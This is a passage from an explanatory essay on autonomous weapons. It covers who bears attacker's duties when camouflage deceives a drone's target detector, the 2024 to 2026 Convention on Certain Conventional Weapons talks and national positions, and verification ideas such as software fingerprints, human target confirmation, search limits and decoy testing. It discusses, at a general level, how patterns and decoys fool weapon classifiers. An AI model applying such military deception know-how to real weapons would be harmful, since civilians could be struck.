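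William Boothby, a retired British air force lawyer, similarly argues in Articles of War's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026) that if the defender deflects a weapon without directing it at something else, the violent act is still that of the state that fired it. He calls his thoughts preliminary and expects many cases between deflection and full control to be difficult.

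The strongest contrary argument comes from Kwik, who would look at what the deceiver could foresee. If an army can foresee that its countermeasure will make a weapon strike indiscriminately, he argues, it takes on the duties of an attacker, including the duty to weigh civilian harm. His reason is that even a careful user often can't detect an adversarial pattern before it works, so civilians would otherwise go unprotected. Applied to the road, the two approaches give these results:

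| What the army does | Who has the attacker's duties under the Oslo Manual | Who has them under Kwik's test |
|---|---|---|
| Paints its truck, with no reason to expect a strike on anything else | The side that launched the drone | The side that launched the drone |
| Paints its truck, expecting the drone to hit civilian vehicles instead | The side that launched the drone, though the painters may breach more general duties | The painters |
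| Puts a pattern on civilian trucks so that the drone attacks them | The army that placed the pattern | The army that placed the pattern |
| Takes over the drone's controls and steers it into a civilian truck | The army that took control | The army that took control |

The approaches differ only in the second row. Kwik expects countermeasures that hide a target to add little risk for civilians, because they usually make a weapon less violent. That doesn't hold for a drone that moves on to the next-best vehicle. But his argument about undetectable patterns is weak when applied to stripes, because anyone can see them and a developer can add them to the training pictures. For ordinary camouflage, it makes more sense to leave the attacker's duties with the side that chose the weapon, the road and the threshold.

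An army that painted stripes on its trucks would still have its own duties. It has to take constant care to spare civilians and, as far as feasible, keep military targets away from them. If it deliberately drove those trucks among civilian cars, it would violate these duties, regardless of who counted as the attacker.

Any of this would be hard to prove. The only record of what the painters expected might be in their own files, and the drone's last images may have been destroyed with it. Kwik notes that the weapon's user is probably the only party able to work out what went wrong, and urges users to keep proper records.

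### Where the talks stand

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

An expert group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also calls for realistic tests, a review of any change that significantly affects how a weapon picks targets, and limits on target types, area, duration and number of attacks.

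The group adopted a final text by consensus on 4 September 2026, after making cuts. Delegates described the cuts at a meeting the following week, recorded in an unofficial automatic transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Brazil said that the text no longer referred to reliability, predictability and traceability, and no longer recognised the prohibition on weapons whose effects users can't anticipate or limit. The United States and France said that the review of modified weapons needed more work. These provisions are among the most important for deception, because a decoy makes a weapon less predictable and retraining modifies it.

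The final text defines these weapons by what they can do. The group's chair explained in a second United Nations transcript that what a system was designed for doesn't matter. A drone that can pick its own target from the class "truck" would therefore seem to count, even if its operator normally picks the target. The chair distinguished this kind of selection from an attack on a particular formation that people have identified themselves.

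The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed one. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the compromise gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

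Most of the positions below come from the September meetings:

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Wants more work on how existing law applies, and voluntary exchanges about national practice |
| Russia | Sees no convincing case for new bans or limits, and would let each state choose its form of human control |
| China | Supports developing rules within the convention, under a mandate acceptable to all |
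| India | Wants more time for discussion and no stigma on new technology |
| United Kingdom | Wants a new mandate that builds on the agreed text and keeps the consensus |
| France | Could accept negotiations, and wants more expert work on tests and modified weapons |
| Germany | Wants further work towards a meaningful instrument |
| Türkiye | Opposes a binding treaty |
| Brazil, Austria, Mexico | Want to negotiate an agreement now, which Brazil and Austria say should be a new protocol |

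Ukraine, which says it has tested a fully autonomous weapon, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026).

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. Its reason, given in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), is that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when or where.

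Support for negotiations has grown quickly. The peace organisation WILPF counted over 40 states in favour at the start of a week of expert talks in 2026 and over 70 at the end. By August, supporters included 66 parties to the convention, just over half its members, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026).

Votes at the United Nations have changed less. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject in 2023, with 152 states in favour, 4 against and 11 abstaining. In 2024 the vote was 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament before the full Assembly votes. The ICRC describes that resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, whereas the 2024 one only set up consultations. So nearly as many governments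 supported a much stronger request, though such votes aren't binding.

A binding treaty would be of limited use without the states most able to build these weapons, as Singapore argued in September. But waiting for those states to join could mean having no rules while thousands of the weapons enter service.

### Checking software that changes

Inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't identify a drone's detector from the outside, and the drone's owner can replace the detector overnight. They could identify it by reading the software, but that would also help a potential enemy deceive the weapon. Türkiye said in September that nothing in the agreed text should require states to share source code or training data.

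A digital fingerprint would reveal much less. It is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file, and it changes if someone alters the file. An army could give a neutral body the fingerprint of each approved detector. If investigators could read the software on a captured drone, they could compute its fingerprint and look for a match. This would show whether the drone ran an approved version, but not how good that version was.

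Frequent updates would make registration a lot of work. A country with 70 systems, the number Ukraine says it has, would have to register about 1,800 fingerprints a year if it retrained each system every two weeks. The register would also be of little use unless someone tested each version.

### A person who confirms each target

On the shared road, an operator who looked at the civilian truck before the attack might have noticed its colour, its load or the family in the cab. Confirmation helps most when the person can see something the detector ignored, and much less when the target is 15 pixels wide, because the person sees the same 15 pixels. The operator may also approve whatever the software marks because they trust it too much, a tendency called automation bias.

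Requiring a person to check each target would take little labour. If 110 Hornets fly in a day and each marks five vehicles, checking every vehicle for 20 seconds takes about three hours in total. The main problem is that the checks depend on a radio link, which jamming can cut. A drone that locks on from 500 metres away needs the link only until then, but at 30 metres per second it takes another 17 seconds to reach the target, and a civilian car could drive into its path in that time. The requirement would effectively ban drones that have no link.

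That makes part of this rule unusually easy to check. If investigators recover an attack drone with no antenna or fibre-optic cable, they know nobody confirmed its target in flight, though they would still have to rule out that it was programmed to fly to fixed coordinates. Finding an antenna proves little, since a software setting may let the drone attack without waiting for confirmation.

The text agreed in September doesn't appear to require confirmation of each target. Italy said people can exercise the required judgement and control directly or indirectly, and Türkiye said it didn't understand the text to require constant direct control.

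### Limits on targets, area and time

A shorter search gives a detector fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose a drone wrongly flags a civilian vehicle once every 20 minutes on average. It has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in an hour of searching, but only a 22% chance in five minutes. Twelve drones searching for five minutes each will together make as many mistakes as one drone searching for an hour, so the limit on search time has to cover the whole operation. The December draft partly allowed for this by mentioning the number of attacks as well as their duration.

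Limiting the types of target that autonomous weapons may attack could prevent more harm. Tanks and missile launchers have no close civilian equivalents, but army trucks do. A ban on autonomous attacks against trucks on shared roads would have prevented the strike in the example. It would also greatly reduce the Hornet's military value, because supply trucks are among its main targets. An army could still attack trucks if a person confirmed each target, as long as the communication link to the weapon kept working.

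The ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons against people would prevent mistakes that better software may not. A picture often can't show whether a person is a soldier or a farmer, and a wounded soldier whom the law protects may look much like one taking cover. The ban would change little for DevDroid's machine guns, which already have automatic fire switched off for fear of hitting friendly soldiers, but it would be a greater military loss for an army trying to stop infantry under heavy jamming.

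Other states could check some limits by examining hardware. A drone whose battery lasts 15 minutes can't search for an hour, and wreckage shows how far a drone flew. An area limit would be hard to check, because an army would have to announce where it planned to attack. A captured detector's list of classes can be misleading. It may include "person" so that the drone can attack people, or so that it can call off an attack when people are nearby, and the difference may be a single line elsewhere in the program.

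### Tests against decoys and civilian vehicles

An international testing rule would have to cover mistaken attacks on civilians as well as on decoys. A weapon whose detector rejects every inflatable tank will waste fewer munitions, but it may still attack school buses. Attacking a decoy also endangers civilians if the decoy stands beside their homes, so an army that tests for both kinds of mistake learns more about the harm its weapon could do. To test a drone on a road shared by army and civilian vehicles, testers should hide the army truck from the detector and record what the drone attacks instead.

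Testing delays each update, which gives a new paint scheme more time to fool the weapon. An agreement could shorten the delay by requiring a quick automatic test after every update and new test flights only after larger changes. Governments would then have to agree on what counts as a larger change. Training a detector to recognise striped trucks would surely count as one under the December draft, because it affects how the weapon identifies targets.

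A neutral laboratory could keep a secret set of pictures of ambulances, buses and civilian trucks, run each detector on them in a sealed computer, and announce only whether it passed, which would tell an enemy little about which decoys work. Investigators could then use the fingerprint to check whether a captured drone ran a version that had passed. But an army could pass with a cautious threshold and lower it before launch, so the fingerprint would have to cover the settings as well as the detector. No such laboratory appears to exist, and a government would have to trust it with some of its most sensitive software.

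### Exchanging incident reports

The December draft asked states to investigate and report incidents internally, but did not ask them to share the reports with each other. The United States favours voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law to these weapons, which it says would build confidence, and India also wants states to share good practice. Exchanging reports of mistakes would go further. If several armies built their detectors from the same public network, a report that one detector confuses fuel tankers with missile launchers could help the other armies prevent the same mistake. After a stray strike near a border, a prompt report could also help the other government judge whether the strike was deliberate.

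A detailed report would show an enemy how to deceive the weapon, so a short one could leave out the pictures and scores and give only the place, time, what the weapon hit, and whether a person had chosen the target. This would do little military harm, though it might embarrass a government and expose it to claims for compensation.

Other states could check whether a reported strike took place, and sometimes whether a government had left one out. After the Molniya strike in Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators could examine the site and similar drones without Russia's help. They would have had much less evidence if the drone had crashed in an empty field or on territory that Russia held. The cause of a strike is harder to check, because only the drone's owner is likely to have the detector's records, and a drone without a link may leave no records. An agreement could require each drone to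 store its last few pictures and scores in a crash-resistant memory chip, but whoever reached the wreck first could also use them to learn how to fool later drones.
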